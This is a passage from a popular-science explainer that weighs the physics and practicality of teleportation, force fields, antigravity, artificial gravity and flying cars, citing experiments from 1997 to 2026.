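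*Experimental quantum teleportation* (Bouwmeester, Pan and colleagues, 1997) reported the first teleportation of a photon's polarisation, in Innsbruck. A pulse of ultraviolet light passed through a crystal and created an entangled pair of photons. A mirror sent the pulse back through the crystal to create a second pair. One photon of the second pair was the one to be teleported, and detecting its partner showed that it was on its way. It then met a photon from the first pair at a half-reflecting mirror. If one photon came out on each side, the two were in the entangled state HV − VH, where H and V stand for horizontal and vertical polarisation. The method could identify only this one of four possible states, so it could succeed at most a quarter of the time. About 68 per cent of the apparent successes were false, because the crystal sometimes emitted two pairs in one direction and none in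 the other. When the team counted only events in which the partner photon was detected, the teleported photons were 70 per cent polarised in the right direction, which corresponds to a fidelity of 0.85.

Twenty years later, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Ground-to-satellite quantum teleportation*, teleported quantum states from an observatory 5,100 metres up in Tibet to the Chinese satellite Micius. Only one photon in roughly 13,000 reached the satellite when it was overhead, and one in 160,000 when it was low in the sky. The team recorded 911 successes during 32 passes. They calculated that a single success through 1,200 kilometres of optical fibre, with the same source, would have taken 380 billion years.

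In this experiment, the entangled source and the joint measurement were both on the ground, so the photon that received the state flew up to the satellite in the ordinary way. Ma and colleagues point out that the teleportation itself therefore covers only a laboratory-scale distance, and that this layout loses nearly as many photons as sending the original photon directly. In a later experiment, Micius helped to transfer a state between two ground stations over a total of 1,200 kilometres.

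Fibre experiments have concentrated on sharing cables with ordinary data. This is difficult because bright data signals scatter off the glass and produce stray photons, which can swamp a signal made of single photons. In *Quantum teleportation coexisting with classical communications in optical fiber*, Thomas, Yeh and colleagues (2024) used a wavelength at which few stray photons appear, narrow filters and precise timing. They teleported quantum states alongside a 400-gigabit-per-second data signal running at about 150 times the power it needed, and the fidelity was within a percentage point of its value without the long fibre. The data signal also crossed Chicago through installed cables, but the fibre it shared with the quantum signal was on spools in a laboratory.

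Two field trials in 2026 used fibre installed in cities. Borowska, Andrewski and colleagues sent the teleported photons round a Deutsche Telekom test loop in Berlin (*Quantum Teleportation of Polarization States on Live Metropolitan Fiber*, 2026). Temperature and vibration change the polarisation of light in buried cable, so equipment at each end corrected for this. The average fidelity was 0.914 without an added 100-gigabit signal and 0.904 with it, a difference well within the margin of error. Song, Zhao and colleagues linked three sites in Chengdu with fibre that guides light mainly through air (*Quantum teleportation over a field-deployed hollow-core fibre network*, 2026). This fibre produced about a thousandth of the stray light of solid glass, and the polarisation and timing stayed steady for seven hours without active correction.

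| Experiment | Distance | Average fidelity | Successes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innsbruck, 1997 | Laboratory bench | 0.85 | Not given |
| Micius, 2017 | 500 to 1,400 km, ground to orbit | 0.80 ± 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Northwestern University, 2024 | 30.2 km, fibre on spools | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0.09 at most |
| Berlin, 2026 | 30 km, installed fibre | 0.90 ± 0.03 | About 0.1 |
| Chengdu, 2026 | 15.3 km, installed hollow-core fibre | 0.86 ± 0.03 | About 10 |

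Not all of the teams produced a corrected photon that could then be used. The Micius team made the correction during data analysis, and in the Northwestern and Chengdu experiments the receiver measured the photon before the joint measurement. Quantum theory predicts the same statistics whichever measurement comes first, so these results still confirm the effect. Other groups have made the correction in real time, including one that teleported states over 143 kilometres between two of the Canary Islands.

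### The largest teleported system

The answer depends on whether one counts the atoms involved or the information transferred. *Quantum teleportation between light and matter* (Sherson et al., 2006) reports the transfer of a light pulse's state to a gas of about a trillion caesium atoms in a glass cell 25 millimetres across. In *Deterministic quantum teleportation between distant atomic objects* (2012), both the sending and receiving systems were gas samples, each containing around a trillion atoms according to the review *Advances in Quantum Teleportation* (2015). But the experiment teleported only the state of the collective spin, which is the sum of the atoms' tiny magnetic orientations. It did not transfer the state of each atom, much as copying the average wind speed in a storm does not copy the motion of every air molecule.

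*Teleportation transition of surface codes on a superconducting quantum processor* (Zou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the largest case, counted in qubits. The team transferred the joint state of 49 qubits to 49 others on the same chip. Together, the 49 stored one protected qubit in a code that lets a computer detect and correct errors. The protected qubit's error rate rose from 1.4 per cent before the transfer to 2.5 per cent afterwards. The chip could not yet measure qubits and act on the results in time, so the team replaced the ordinary message with quantum gates between the two groups, a shortcut that would not work between distant places.

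Starr (2026) reports in *Breakthrough* that Jietai Jing's group in Shanghai ran 100 teleportation channels side by side, each carrying one point of a ten-by-ten image of the letter Q. The average fidelity was 0.60, while the limit without entanglement is 0.52 for the kind of light state used. Jing warned against imagining that a picture disappears in one place and appears in another.

A 70-kilogram person contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. Even at one qubit per atom, which is far too few, teleporting them at Chengdu's rate of ten qubits a second would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ years, more than a billion times the age of the universe. Errors accumulate too. If each of 49 independent qubits arrives with a fidelity of 0.9, the fidelity of the whole set is about 0.006. The receiver would also need enough matter to form a body, already entangled with matter at the sender's end and shielded from every stray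 photon and air molecule. No known law sets a maximum size for quantum teleportation, so teleporting a person is allowed but extremely impractical.

### Scanning a body and sending the description

A scan-and-rebuild machine would record where the atoms or cells are, transmit the record and assemble a copy. It would not need entanglement. The best-known estimate of the transmission time comes from four physics students at the University of Leicester. In *Travelling by Teleportation*, Roberts, Nelms and colleagues (2012) considered beaming a person up to a space station in geostationary orbit. For the body, they counted only the DNA in one cell, about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ bits. For the brain, they used 2.6 × 10⁴² bits, which rose to 4.55 × 10⁴² with a code to guard against transmission errors. At their assumed data rate of 3 × 10¹⁹ bits per second, the transfer would take 4.85 × 10¹⁵ years, about 350,000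 times the age of the universe.

Nearly all of that figure comes from the Bekenstein bound, the maximum information that a region of a given size and energy could hold. Only a black hole would reach it. Applied to a brain, the bound allows about 17 million billion bits per atom, though a few dozen would be enough to specify the atom's type and position. One contributor to the forum discussion *U. Leicester Students find problems with uploading* (Worldtree, 2013) objected that a copy at that level of detail would mostly record the random jostling of warm molecules.

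Other assumptions make the estimate too low. DNA from one cell would at best produce something like an identical twin, without the traveller's scars or immune memory. The students also assumed an impossible data rate for the radio link, treating every hertz of a half-gigahertz band as a separate channel carrying tens of billions of bits a second. Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel gives about 5 billion bits a second for the whole band, even with a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise. At that rate, sending the students' total number of bits would take nearly 3 × 10²⁵ years.

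An atom-by-atom description is a more sensible starting point. Recording an atom's element takes about 4 bits, and recording its position relative to a neighbour takes about 10 more if three or four bits per direction are enough. For 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, that comes to about 10²⁹ bits. Laboratories have sent more than a petabit (10¹⁵ bits) per second through a single special optical fibre. At one petabit per second, sending the description would take about three million years, and storing it would take about 400 trillion 30-terabyte disks.

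The description could probably be much shorter. More than half of the body is water, and the water molecules don't need to be put back in their original positions. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of the cells and connections in one cubic millimetre of human brain, which filled 1.4 million gigabytes. A map of the whole brain at that resolution would need around 10²² bits, which would take roughly four months to send at a petabit per second. Nobody knows whether such a map would contain enough information to reproduce a person's memories and character, since it records the shapes of the cells but little about the molecules inside them.

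### The energy bill

In some descriptions, the *Star Trek* transporter converts the traveller into energy and back. By E = mc², a 70-kilogram body is equivalent to 6.3 × 10¹⁸ joules, which is about 1,500 megatons of TNT or roughly three weeks of the world's electricity production. The machine would have to contain that energy at departure and supply it again on arrival. It would actually need about twice as much energy on arrival, because every known process that creates matter from energy creates an equal amount of antimatter, in this case 70 kilograms beside the traveller.

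Rebuilding from local matter does not require creating any mass, because the atoms already exist and the machine only has to rearrange the bonds between them. The body is mostly oxygen, carbon and hydrogen, which are all common. The chemical energy stored in its fat and protein is somewhat under a billion joules, about as much as in 20 litres of petrol, though a real assembler would waste far more than that. Sending the data could take more energy than the chemistry. At a trillionth of a joule per bit, which is better than most optical links achieve today, sending 10²⁹ bits would use 10¹⁷ joules, equivalent to 24 megatons of TNT.

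Nobody knows how to assemble a body atom by atom. In 1989 physicists at IBM spelled out the company's name by placing 35 xenon atoms one at a time on a cold metal surface. Building a body in an hour would mean placing 2 × 10²⁴ atoms every second, and the warm, wet tissue would start to move and react before it was complete.

### What measurement limits forbid

Quantum teleportation gets around Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which is often given as the reason a transporter cannot work, because it transfers a quantum state without anyone learning it. Under the principle, the uncertainty in a particle's position multiplied by the uncertainty in its momentum is at least ħ/2, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Together with the no-cloning theorem, this means that no scanner can determine the exact quantum state of a body, and no machine can make a perfect quantum copy while keeping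 the original. Bouwmeester and colleagues open their paper with this problem.

Neither rule forbids a very good approximate copy. Locating a carbon atom to within a hundredth of a nanometre, a small fraction of the length of a chemical bond, makes its speed uncertain by at least 260 metres a second. That is less than the atom's normal thermal motion at body temperature, which is about 460 metres a second in each direction. Hydrogen atoms are lighter, so the scanner would have to locate them about half as precisely to keep the disturbance below their thermal motion. If a mind depended on the exact quantum state of its brain, an approximate copy would not preserve it, but no experiment has shown that minds depend on this.

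The practical limits are harsher, because scanning every atom with X-rays would destroy the tissue. X-rays with a wavelength of a hundredth of a nanometre carry about 124,000 electronvolts per photon, and a few electronvolts are enough to break a chemical bond. The Harvard and Google researchers used electrons, on preserved tissue cut into thousands of slices. A scan-and-rebuild transporter breaks no known law of physics, but it is impractical, and any version that people can now imagine would kill the traveller at the point of departure.

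Physics does not settle whether the copy would be the same person. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a machine on Earth that records the state of every cell in his body while destroying it, and a machine on Mars that builds an exact replica out of new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button and feels that it has travelled. In a second version, the scanner leaves the original alive but damages his heart, so that he has a few days to live and can talk to his replica on Mars. The two cannot be one person, yet this replica is no different from the one in the first version. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is that somebody in the future has one's memories, intentions and character, connected to one's present mental life by a suitable cause, even if that person is not oneself. On this view, being destroyed and replicated is about as good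 as ordinary survival. Philosophers who hold that a person is a particular living body reply that the traveller dies and somebody else wakes up on Mars. Exact quantum teleportation destroys the original state, so it would never leave two people, but the same disagreement would remain about whether the person who arrived was the one who left.

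## Could a field stop matter or cancel gravity?

Physicists know of four fundamental forces. A force field, the immaterial barrier of science fiction, would have to use one of them or a fifth that nobody has found.

| Force | Acts on | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Everything that has energy, including light | Unlimited |
| Electromagnetism | Electric charges and magnets | Unlimited |
| Strong nuclear force | Quarks, and the protons and neutrons they form | About 10⁻¹⁵ metres |
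| Weak nuclear force | Quarks, electrons and neutrinos | About 10⁻¹⁸ metres |

If the particle that carries a force has mass m, the force fades beyond a distance of about ħ/(mc), where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and c is the speed of light. The weak force's carriers are nearly a hundred times as heavy as a proton, so its range is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres. The strong force binds quarks into protons and neutrons. A remnant of it, carried mainly by lighter particles called pions, holds neighbouring protons and neutrons together over about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres. An atom is some 70,000 times wider than that, so neither nuclear force reaches from one atom to the next.

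Gravity has unlimited range, but it attracts, so it could pull a missile towards a ship, not keep one out. It is also very weak. The electric attraction between an electron and a proton is about 2 × 10³⁹ times as strong as their gravitational attraction.

Electromagnetism is strong enough and reaches far enough to stop an object, and it can repel. But ordinary objects contain equal amounts of positive and negative charge, which an electric field pushes in opposite directions. A small net force remains only because the field stretches each atom slightly and is stronger on one side of it than on the other. Magnetic fields do little better, because they repel most materials very weakly. In 1997 physicists in Nijmegen used this repulsion to float a live frog inside a 16-tesla magnet, about 300,000 times as strong as the Earth's field. The same field could turn back a body made mostly of water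 only if it arrived at less than about 1.4 metres a second, a walking pace. Stopping that body at the speed of a rifle bullet, 800 metres a second, would take more than 9,000 tesla, roughly a hundred times the strongest field that any magnet has produced without destroying itself. The force on metal is larger, because a changing field drives currents through it, but a stone or a wooden arrow would get through.

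A brick wall also relies on electric forces, together with the exclusion principle, the quantum rule that no two electrons can occupy the same state. Freeman Dyson and Andrew Lenard showed in 1967 that bulk matter would collapse without this principle. When a hand presses on a wall, the electron clouds of the outermost atoms begin to overlap. The low-energy states there are already full, so the electrons have to move into higher-energy states, which takes a push. This resistance begins only when atoms are within a few ten-billionths of a metre of each other, so a wall can push back only where it has atoms.

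A barrier that stopped any object in empty space would therefore need an undiscovered force that acts strongly on ordinary atoms over several metres. The searches behind Sean Carroll's argument about everyday matter leave very little room for such a force. Engineers have had more success with narrower tasks, such as keeping air out of a vacuum or deflecting charged particles.

### Plasma against air and lasers

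In many films, a spacecraft hangar stays open to space while an invisible curtain keeps the air in. Ady Hershcovitch of Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York described a very small version, the plasma window, in 1995. Its purpose was to let particle beams pass from a vacuum into the air. *The Plasma Window*, by Hershcovitch, Johnson and Lanza, explains that an electric arc burns along the middle of a cooled tube and turns the gas there into plasma, which is gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. At 12,000 kelvin, the plasma has the same pressure as gas at room temperature but a fortieth of the density. It is also more viscous, because a gas's viscosity rises with temperature. Very little of it therefore leaks through the tube, so pumps can maintain a vacuum at the far end. The walls of the tube keep the arc in place without any external magnet.

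A plasma window used an arc 2.36 millimetres wide and 4 centimetres long to separate the atmosphere from a chamber at about 1/24,000 of atmospheric pressure. *Plasma Window as Vacuum Atmosphere Interface for Various Applications* (Hershcovitch, 2018) reports that the window has held back 9 bar, about nine times atmospheric pressure, and that a beam of protons has crossed it with no measurable loss of energy.

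Plasma windows are hard to widen. *Experimental study of plasma window* (2013) describes tests with a power supply of up to 30 kilowatts. A 3-millimetre opening reduced the pressure by a factor of 800, but a 6-millimetre opening reduced it by a factor of only 200. The largest opening mentioned in *Development of the Thomson scattering measurement system for cascade arc device* (2023) is 20 millimetres, demonstrated in 2019. If the power had to grow in proportion to the area, and a 6-millimetre window used the full 30 kilowatts, a doorway of two square metres would need about 2 gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors. The plasma barely resists solid objects, so a person could walk through it, but the gas would be twice as hot as the surface of the Sun.

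Stopping a laser requires a much denser plasma, because a plasma reflects only light below a certain frequency, which rises with the square root of the density of its free electrons. In *Shields Up! The Physics of Star Wars*, three University of Leicester students, McGuire, Toohie and Pohl (2013), imagined a magnetic field holding a layer of plasma around a ship. They calculated the density needed to reflect visible light and concluded that a field of less than 5 tesla would balance the pressure of such a plasma at 1,000 kelvin. That is not far above the field of a strong hospital MRI scanner.

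The paper's own formula gives about 16 tesla for green light. The lower figure appears to come from using the light's frequency in cycles per second instead of the angular frequency, which is 2π times larger. The plasma would also need around 160 times as many free electrons as there are molecules in the same volume of air. At 1,000 kelvin, most of those electrons would rejoin their atoms and the shield would disappear. At 10,000 kelvin, the required field rises to about 50 tesla.

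The shield would also stop the pilot from seeing out, because it would reflect visible light from outside. The students suggested an ultraviolet camera, since ultraviolet light has a high enough frequency to pass through. For the same reason, an enemy could fire an ultraviolet laser through the shield.

### Magnetic shields against radiation

Charged particles are much easier for a field to stop, and they endanger astronauts. The Sun occasionally releases bursts of protons, mostly with energies of up to about 100 million electronvolts. Cosmic rays from elsewhere in the Galaxy arrive steadily, with energies of a billion electronvolts or more. Desiati and D'Onghia (2022), in *CREW HaT*, put the expected dose for a trip to Mars at 1,200 millisieverts, compared with 80 to 160 for six months on the International Space Station. Thicker walls help, but the fastest particles break up atomic nuclei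 in the wall and produce a shower of secondary radiation inside.

A magnetic field bends the path of a charged particle without slowing it down. In a field of one tesla, a proton of 100 million electronvolts moves in a circle with a radius of 1.5 metres. For a proton of a billion electronvolts, the radius is 5.7 metres. The field must be at least as deep as this radius to turn back a particle that arrives head-on. Engineers therefore rate a shield by its field strength multiplied by its depth, in tesla-metres.

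The Earth's magnetic field protects the planet's inhabitants in a similar way. Bamford, Bingham and Hapgood (2007), in *Shielding Spacecraft*, think the creators of *Star Trek* probably borrowed the idea of deflector shields from it. Engineers proposed several shields for real spacecraft in the 1960s, but most needed far too much power. Bamford and colleagues argue that the calculations for those shields left out the solar wind, the thin plasma that streams out from the Sun. When the solar wind meets a magnet, its electrons turn back sooner than its much heavier ions. This separates the charges and creates a thin layer of electric field, which can push faster particles aside.

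*An exploration of the effectiveness of artificial mini-magnetospheres* (Bamford, Kellett and colleagues, 2014) applies this idea to a superconducting coil with a three-metre radius. In a severe solar storm, the crew would release about 130 grams of xenon to thicken the plasma. In a simulation, the layer kept out every particle with 100,000 times the energy of the background plasma and 95 per cent of those with a million times that energy. The background was at about 5 electronvolts, so taken at face value these particles had 0.5 million and 5 million electronvolts, well below the 70 to 100 million a proton needs to penetrate a spacecraft's hull. The xenon should improve the performance, but Bamford and colleagues describe their equations as rules of thumb and report that nobody has tested even a prototype in space.

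Other designs rely on the magnetic field alone. Desiati and D'Onghia's CREW HaT would surround the living quarters with eight superconducting coils, which unfold after launch and produce fields of up to about 10 tesla. Particles could still enter easily at the two open ends. Much of the design work goes into keeping the coils from tearing themselves apart, because their curved sections must withstand forces of about 900 tons.

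*Active Radiation Shield for Space Exploration Missions* (Battiston, Burger and colleagues, 2012), a study for the European Space Agency, considered magnetic shields of 4 to 5 tesla-metres, enough to turn back head-on protons of up to about 600 to 800 million electronvolts. The team calculated that the field and the material of the spacecraft together would reduce the cosmic-ray dose by 40 per cent compared with empty space. They had helped to build a three-ton superconducting magnet for AMS-02, a particle detector on the space station. The magnet passed its tests for spaceflight, but the detector flew without it.

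Permanent magnets need neither power nor cooling. In *A First-Order Assessment of Permanent Magnet Deflection for Space Radiation Protection*, Parisi, Capuzzo Dolcetta and colleagues (2026) propose a panel of 1,482 neodymium cubes, each three centimetres wide, to protect an area about the size of the panel two or three metres behind it. They expect it to deflect about 20 per cent of solar protons with energies between 0.1 and 10 million electronvolts, but they say most solar events involve protons of 20 to 100 million electronvolts. They leave a full comparison with ordinary shielding for later, but the magnets look worse in this lower energy range, because less than a millimetre of aluminium stops a proton of 10 million electronvolts. An aluminium sheet of that thickness and the size of the panel would weigh between two and three kilograms.

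| Design | Mass | Power | Estimated protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamford and colleagues, 2014 | 1.5 tonnes | 16 kW, plus 5 kW for cooling and control | No firm figure for a real solar storm |
| Desiati and D'Onghia, 2022 | 24 tonnes | 57.6 kW for cooling | About 40% of protons at 100 million electronvolts |
| Parisi and colleagues, 2026 | Under 0.3 tonnes | None | About 20% of protons at 0.1 to 10 million electronvolts, from one direction |

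### Why nothing screens gravity

A metal box keeps out an electric field because metal contains both positive and negative charge, and its electrons can move. An outside field draws electrons to one side of the box and leaves the other side positive. The separated charges produce their own field, which cancels the outside field within the box. A gravity screen would have to do the same with positive and negative mass, but as far as anyone knows, mass has only one sign, so any material placed under a person's feet adds its own pull to the Earth's. A wide lead plate one metre thick would increase the person's weight by about one part in two million.

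Negative mass, which is related to the negative energy that warp drives require, would repel ordinary matter instead of attracting it. A wide floor of negative mass could cancel the Earth's gravity for people standing on it, but the floor would need about 23 million tonnes of negative mass per square metre.

A screen made of ordinary material would also conflict with the conservation of energy. In H. G. Wells's novel *The First Men in the Moon* (1901), an inventor reaches the Moon using a substance that blocks gravity. Suppose a plate of it made everything above it weightless, all the way out into space. If stepping onto the plate took no effort, a wheel with one half over the plate would turn forever, because the other half would always be heavier. To conserve energy, stepping onto the plate would have to take 63 million joules per kilogram, as much as escaping the Earth's gravity from the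 ground.

Gravity also differs from electricity in its effect on different materials. Two objects of the same mass can carry different charges, so an electric field can accelerate one more than the other. Under the equivalence principle, gravity gives everything in the same place the same acceleration, whatever it is made of. A heavier object feels a stronger pull, but it also resists acceleration more, by the same factor. In general relativity, this is because the curvature of spacetime affects the motion of all objects alike. An inventor therefore can't find a material that gravity accelerates less than others.

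Experiments have tested the equivalence principle very precisely. The French satellite MICROSCOPE compared titanium with platinum and found no difference in how they fell, to within a few parts in 10¹⁵. *Muon beams towards muonium physics* (2026) reports that two kinds of rubidium atom fall at the same rate to about one part in 10¹². Rubidium atoms on China's Tiangong space station also fell with the same acceleration, according to Conover's *Free-falling atoms in space put a new twist on Galileo's gravity test* (2026). Dumé's *Einstein's equivalence principle put to two new tests* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment and one in space, both of which support general relativity.

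### How antimatter falls

Until 2023 nobody had shown directly that antimatter falls downwards. Physicists test this with antihydrogen, whose atoms consist of an antiproton and a positron, which have the opposite charges to a proton and an electron. These atoms annihilate on contact with ordinary matter, so physicists have to hold them in a magnetic trap. A magnetic field that changes by only 1.8 thousandths of a tesla per metre pulls on antihydrogen as hard as the Earth's gravity does, so a small error in the trap's field could hide the effect of gravity.

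The ALPHA-g experiment at CERN held about 100 antihydrogen atoms at a time in a vertical trap, with the magnetic fields controlled to at least one part in 10,000. The researchers weakened the magnets at the top and bottom over 20 seconds to let the atoms escape. Simulations predicted that if antihydrogen fell like hydrogen, about 20 per cent of the atoms would leave through the top and 80 per cent through the bottom. In the experiment, about a quarter left through the top. The team then repeated the release with 13 settings of an additional magnetic field, which either opposed or reinforced gravity, to find the setting at which equal numbers escaped in both directions.

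The antihydrogen accelerated downwards at 0.75 ± 0.13 ± 0.16 g, where the first uncertainty comes from the measurements and the second from the simulation. The combined uncertainty is about 0.21 g. The result differs from the normal 1 g by 1.2 times that uncertainty, which could easily be due to chance. It differs from an upward acceleration of 1 g by more than eight times the uncertainty, so the experiment rules out antihydrogen as a source of antigravity. It cannot yet exclude a difference of, say, 10 per cent between how matter and antimatter fall.

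*Fundamental Physics in 2025* (2025) still gives the same figure. The goal of ALPHA-g and two other experiments at CERN, AEgIS and GBAR, is a precision of 1 per cent. *The 2027-2034 Vision for Nuclear Physics in Canada* (2026) describes plans to upgrade the ALPHA apparatus between 2026 and 2030, while CERN's accelerators are shut down. Most of an antiproton's mass comes from the energy that binds its parts together. Some physicists therefore want to test muonium, an electron bound to an antimuon (the antimatter partner of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron), because nearly all its mass comes from the particles themselves. The muonium experiments are still being designed.

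### Babson, Bahnson and the aircraft companies

The search for antigravity attracted substantial funding after the Second World War. Roger Babson, an American investment adviser, founded the Gravity Research Foundation in 1949. He believed that Newton's laws had helped him predict the stock market crash of 1929. He also blamed gravity for the death of his sister, who drowned as a child, writing that it "seized her like a dragon". His foundation offered prizes for ideas about antigravity devices and materials that could insulate against gravity, reflect it or absorb it.

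Few scientists entered the competition. One of the foundation's bulletins cited Jesus walking on water as evidence that gravity shields were possible, according to *The Chapel Hill Conference in Context* (Rickles, 2011). The science writer Martin Gardner called the foundation "perhaps the most useless scientific project of the twentieth century".

In 1953 the young physicist Bryce DeWitt won the $1,000 first prize with an essay written in one evening. Rickles (2021), in *Behind the scenes of the 1957 Chapel Hill Conference*, summarises his argument that antigravity is impossible because gravity has no positive and negative charges. DeWitt added that a quantum theory of gravity might widen the possibilities, but that nobody was paying for the research. The following year's winners, Richard Arnowitt and Stanley Deser, proposed turning gravity into nuclear energy. Their essay was a hoax, but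 it impressed potential backers in industry and the armed forces.

George Rideout, who ran the competition, sent DeWitt's essay to wealthy acquaintances. One of them was Agnew Bahnson, who owned an air-conditioning company in North Carolina and hoped to build an antigravity aircraft. In 1955 he founded the Institute of Field Physics at the University of North Carolina and put DeWitt and the mathematical physicist Cécile DeWitt-Morette in charge. The physicist John Wheeler, who advised Bahnson, compared antigravity research to the nineteenth-century search for perpetual motion. He insisted that all the institute's publicity state that the institute had no connection with such work. Bahnson went on experimenting privately with Thomas Townsend Brown, an inventor whose high-voltage devices seemed to lift themselves. The devices worked by driving charged air downwards. Bahnson invited physicists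 to assess the experiments, and their assessments disappointed him every time.

Aircraft companies were interested too. The Glenn L. Martin Company, which later became part of Lockheed Martin, set up a research institute in Baltimore and hired Louis Witten to study gravity. Its vice-president, George Trimble, thought most people in the field were "mad men and quacks". In a speech quoted in TWZ's *the truth is the military has been researching anti gravity*, Witten recalled being asked whether some isotope of bismuth might show antigravity. He also said the US Air Force had set up a laboratory at Wright Field in Ohio to follow the company's work, and that it gave him a contract. His publications from those years were on general relativity.

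The money did help physics. In January 1957 the Institute of Field Physics held a conference at Chapel Hill, and the Air Force flew in some participants from abroad. Physicists had argued for decades about whether gravitational waves were real or just an effect of the coordinates used to describe them. Richard Feynman pointed out that a passing wave would make beads slide along a rough stick and warm it by friction, so the wave must carry energy. That argument encouraged the first searches for gravitational waves, which the LIGO detectors recorded in 2015. Rickles believes that gravitational physics would have fallen decades behind without this odd mixture of patrons and physicists. None of the projects produced antigravity, though in 1964 the RAND science panel still forecast a date for gravity control.

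### Artificial gravity by rotation

Weight is easier to imitate than to cancel. People feel weight as the floor pushing up on their feet, and by the equivalence principle, a floor that accelerates towards them in space feels the same. In a rotating ring, the outer wall acts as the floor and pushes the crew towards the centre. The acceleration is ω²r, where r is the radius and ω is the rotation rate in radians per second. At two turns a minute, ω is 0.209, so a ring needs a radius of about 224 metres to produce one g.

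A smaller ring would have to turn faster, and fast rotation makes people sick when they move their heads. Experiments in rotating rooms since the 1960s suggest that most people can tolerate about two turns a minute. At ten turns a minute the radius would be only nine metres, but a standing person's head would feel about 20 per cent less gravity than their feet. In the larger ring, the difference is less than 1 per cent. Its rim moves at 47 metres a second, so a person would feel about 6 per cent heavier when walking with the rotation and about 6 per cent lighter when walking against it.

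The ring would not need exotic materials, because a plain steel hoop turning at that speed would be under about 17 megapascals of stress, less than a tenth of what structural steel can bear. By contrast, a *Star Trek* deck that pulled its crew down with one g would need about 23 million tonnes of ordinary matter under each square metre.

Physics allows artificial gravity by rotation, but it is impractical, mainly because of the cost of putting such a large structure into orbit. The rotating ring would be about 450 metres across, four times the length of the International Space Station. Two cabins at opposite ends of a cable of that length would also work and would need far less material. The crew of Gemini 11 tried a small version in September 1966 by connecting their capsule to an empty rocket stage with a 30-metre tether and slowly rotating the pair. The rotation produced about 0.00015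 g, enough to make loose objects drift to one end of the cabin.

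## Why are there so few flying cars, jet packs and supersonic airliners?

Physics allows flying cars, jet packs and supersonic airliners, and engineers have built and flown all three. An American inventor had government approval for a flying car by 1950, a pilot took off with a rocket on his back in 1961, and supersonic airliners carried passengers across the Atlantic from 1976 to 2003. These machines have remained impractical partly because hovering and flying faster than sound take so much energy, and partly because regulators restrict whether and where they can fly.

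### The power needed to hover

A hovering machine holds itself up by pushing air downwards. The least power it can use is

P = √(T³/2ρA)

P is the power in watts, and T is the thrust in newtons, which equals the machine's weight. ρ is the density of air, about 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre at sea level, and A is the area the rotors sweep, in square metres. Air that passes through a rotor at speed v ends up moving down at 2v, so the thrust is 2ρAv² and the power is T times v. Eliminating v gives the formula. A large rotor moves a lot of air slowly, which takes less power than moving a little air fast.

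A one-tonne vehicle with 10 square metres of rotor needs about 196 kilowatts to hover with ideal rotors. A pilot and jet pack with a combined mass of 120 kilograms and an outlet of 0.05 square metres need about 115 kilowatts, roughly five times as much per kilogram. Real rotors are less efficient, so the flying vehicle would actually need around 260 kilowatts. A 1.5-tonne car on a motorway at 110 kilometres an hour needs about 16 kilowatts to overcome air resistance and the drag of its tyres.

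A battery pack stores about 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. If 300 kilograms of the one-tonne vehicle were batteries, it could hover for about 14 minutes. Kerosene holds about 12 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, so 300 kilograms of it would last nearly three and a half hours, even if the engine wasted three quarters of the energy as heat.

Wings reduce the power needed in forward flight, because they push on far more air than rotors do. The range of a winged electric aircraft is roughly

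R = e × f × η × (L/D)/g

where e is the battery's energy per kilogram, f is the battery's share of the total mass, η is the efficiency of the motors and propellers, L/D is the ratio of lift to drag, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With 720,000 joules per kilogram, a battery share of 0.3, an efficiency of 0.8 and a lift-to-drag ratio of 10, the range is about 176 kilometres, before subtracting the hovering at each end and a safety reserve. Kerosene would take the same aircraft about 2,600 kilometres.

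### From the Airphibian to the air taxi

Robert Fulton's Airphibian first flew in 1946, and in 1950 it became the first flying car to win US government approval. To use it as a car, the driver left the wings, tail and propeller at the airport. Convair, a large aircraft manufacturer, hoped to sell 160,000 small cars that would each attach to a rented wing and engine overhead. Its prototype ran out of fuel and crashed in 1947, reportedly because the pilot had checked the car's fuel gauge instead of the aircraft's. Moulton Taylor's Aerocar, which towed its folded wings as a trailer, won approval in 1956. A manufacturer offered to mass-produce it if Taylor could find 500 buyers, but he found about half that many and built six.

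Winged flying cars were worse at driving and flying than a separate car and aeroplane. Bumpers, a gearbox and road wheels are dead weight in the air, and wings get in the way on the road. They also needed a runway, so the owner still had to drive to an airfield.

Most recent flying car designs are not meant to be driven on roads. An electric air taxi takes off vertically, usually on several propellers, each with its own motor. Electric motors are light and simple enough to spread around an aircraft, which would have been impractical with piston engines.

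The EH216-S, made by the Chinese company EHang, has gone furthest with regulators. It has two seats, no wings and no controls in the cabin, and staff on the ground supervise it over a 5G link. *The flying taxi has been "five years away"* (Moran, 2026) gives its range as 30 kilometres, its maximum flight time as 25 minutes and its list price as 2.39 million yuan (about $330,000). China has certified its design, its production, the individual aircraft and its operators. The operators' certificates cover only sightseeing flights that carry one passenger and return to their starting point.

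EHang planned to start selling tickets to the public in March 2026, at an introductory fare of 299 yuan (about $41). Moran reported that sales had begun, but a reporter who visited the Hefei site in July found no public ticket sales, according to 凤凰网's *亿航智能裁员风波背后* (2026). Only staff and invited passengers were flying. In late June a piloted light aircraft had a serious accident elsewhere in China. The accident had no direct connection with EHang, but it made regulators more cautious and delayed the approval for Hefei (吴, *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, 2026). EHang then withdrew its revenue forecast for the year, although its EH216 aircraft had completed nearly 100,000 flights without a serious accident, by the company's account. In September the company still described commercial service as a future step.

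The American companies Joby and Archer use wings for cruising. Joby's S4 carries a pilot and four passengers at up to 322 kilometres an hour, and the company advertises a range of about 160 kilometres, close to the estimate above. Neither company has a type certificate, the design approval that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires for routine commercial service. *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (Ryan, 2026) reports that both have postponed their first US passenger flights. Joby still has to complete the tests in which FAA pilots fly the aircraft. As of November, Archer had not yet made a piloted flight that switched from hovering to flying on its wings.

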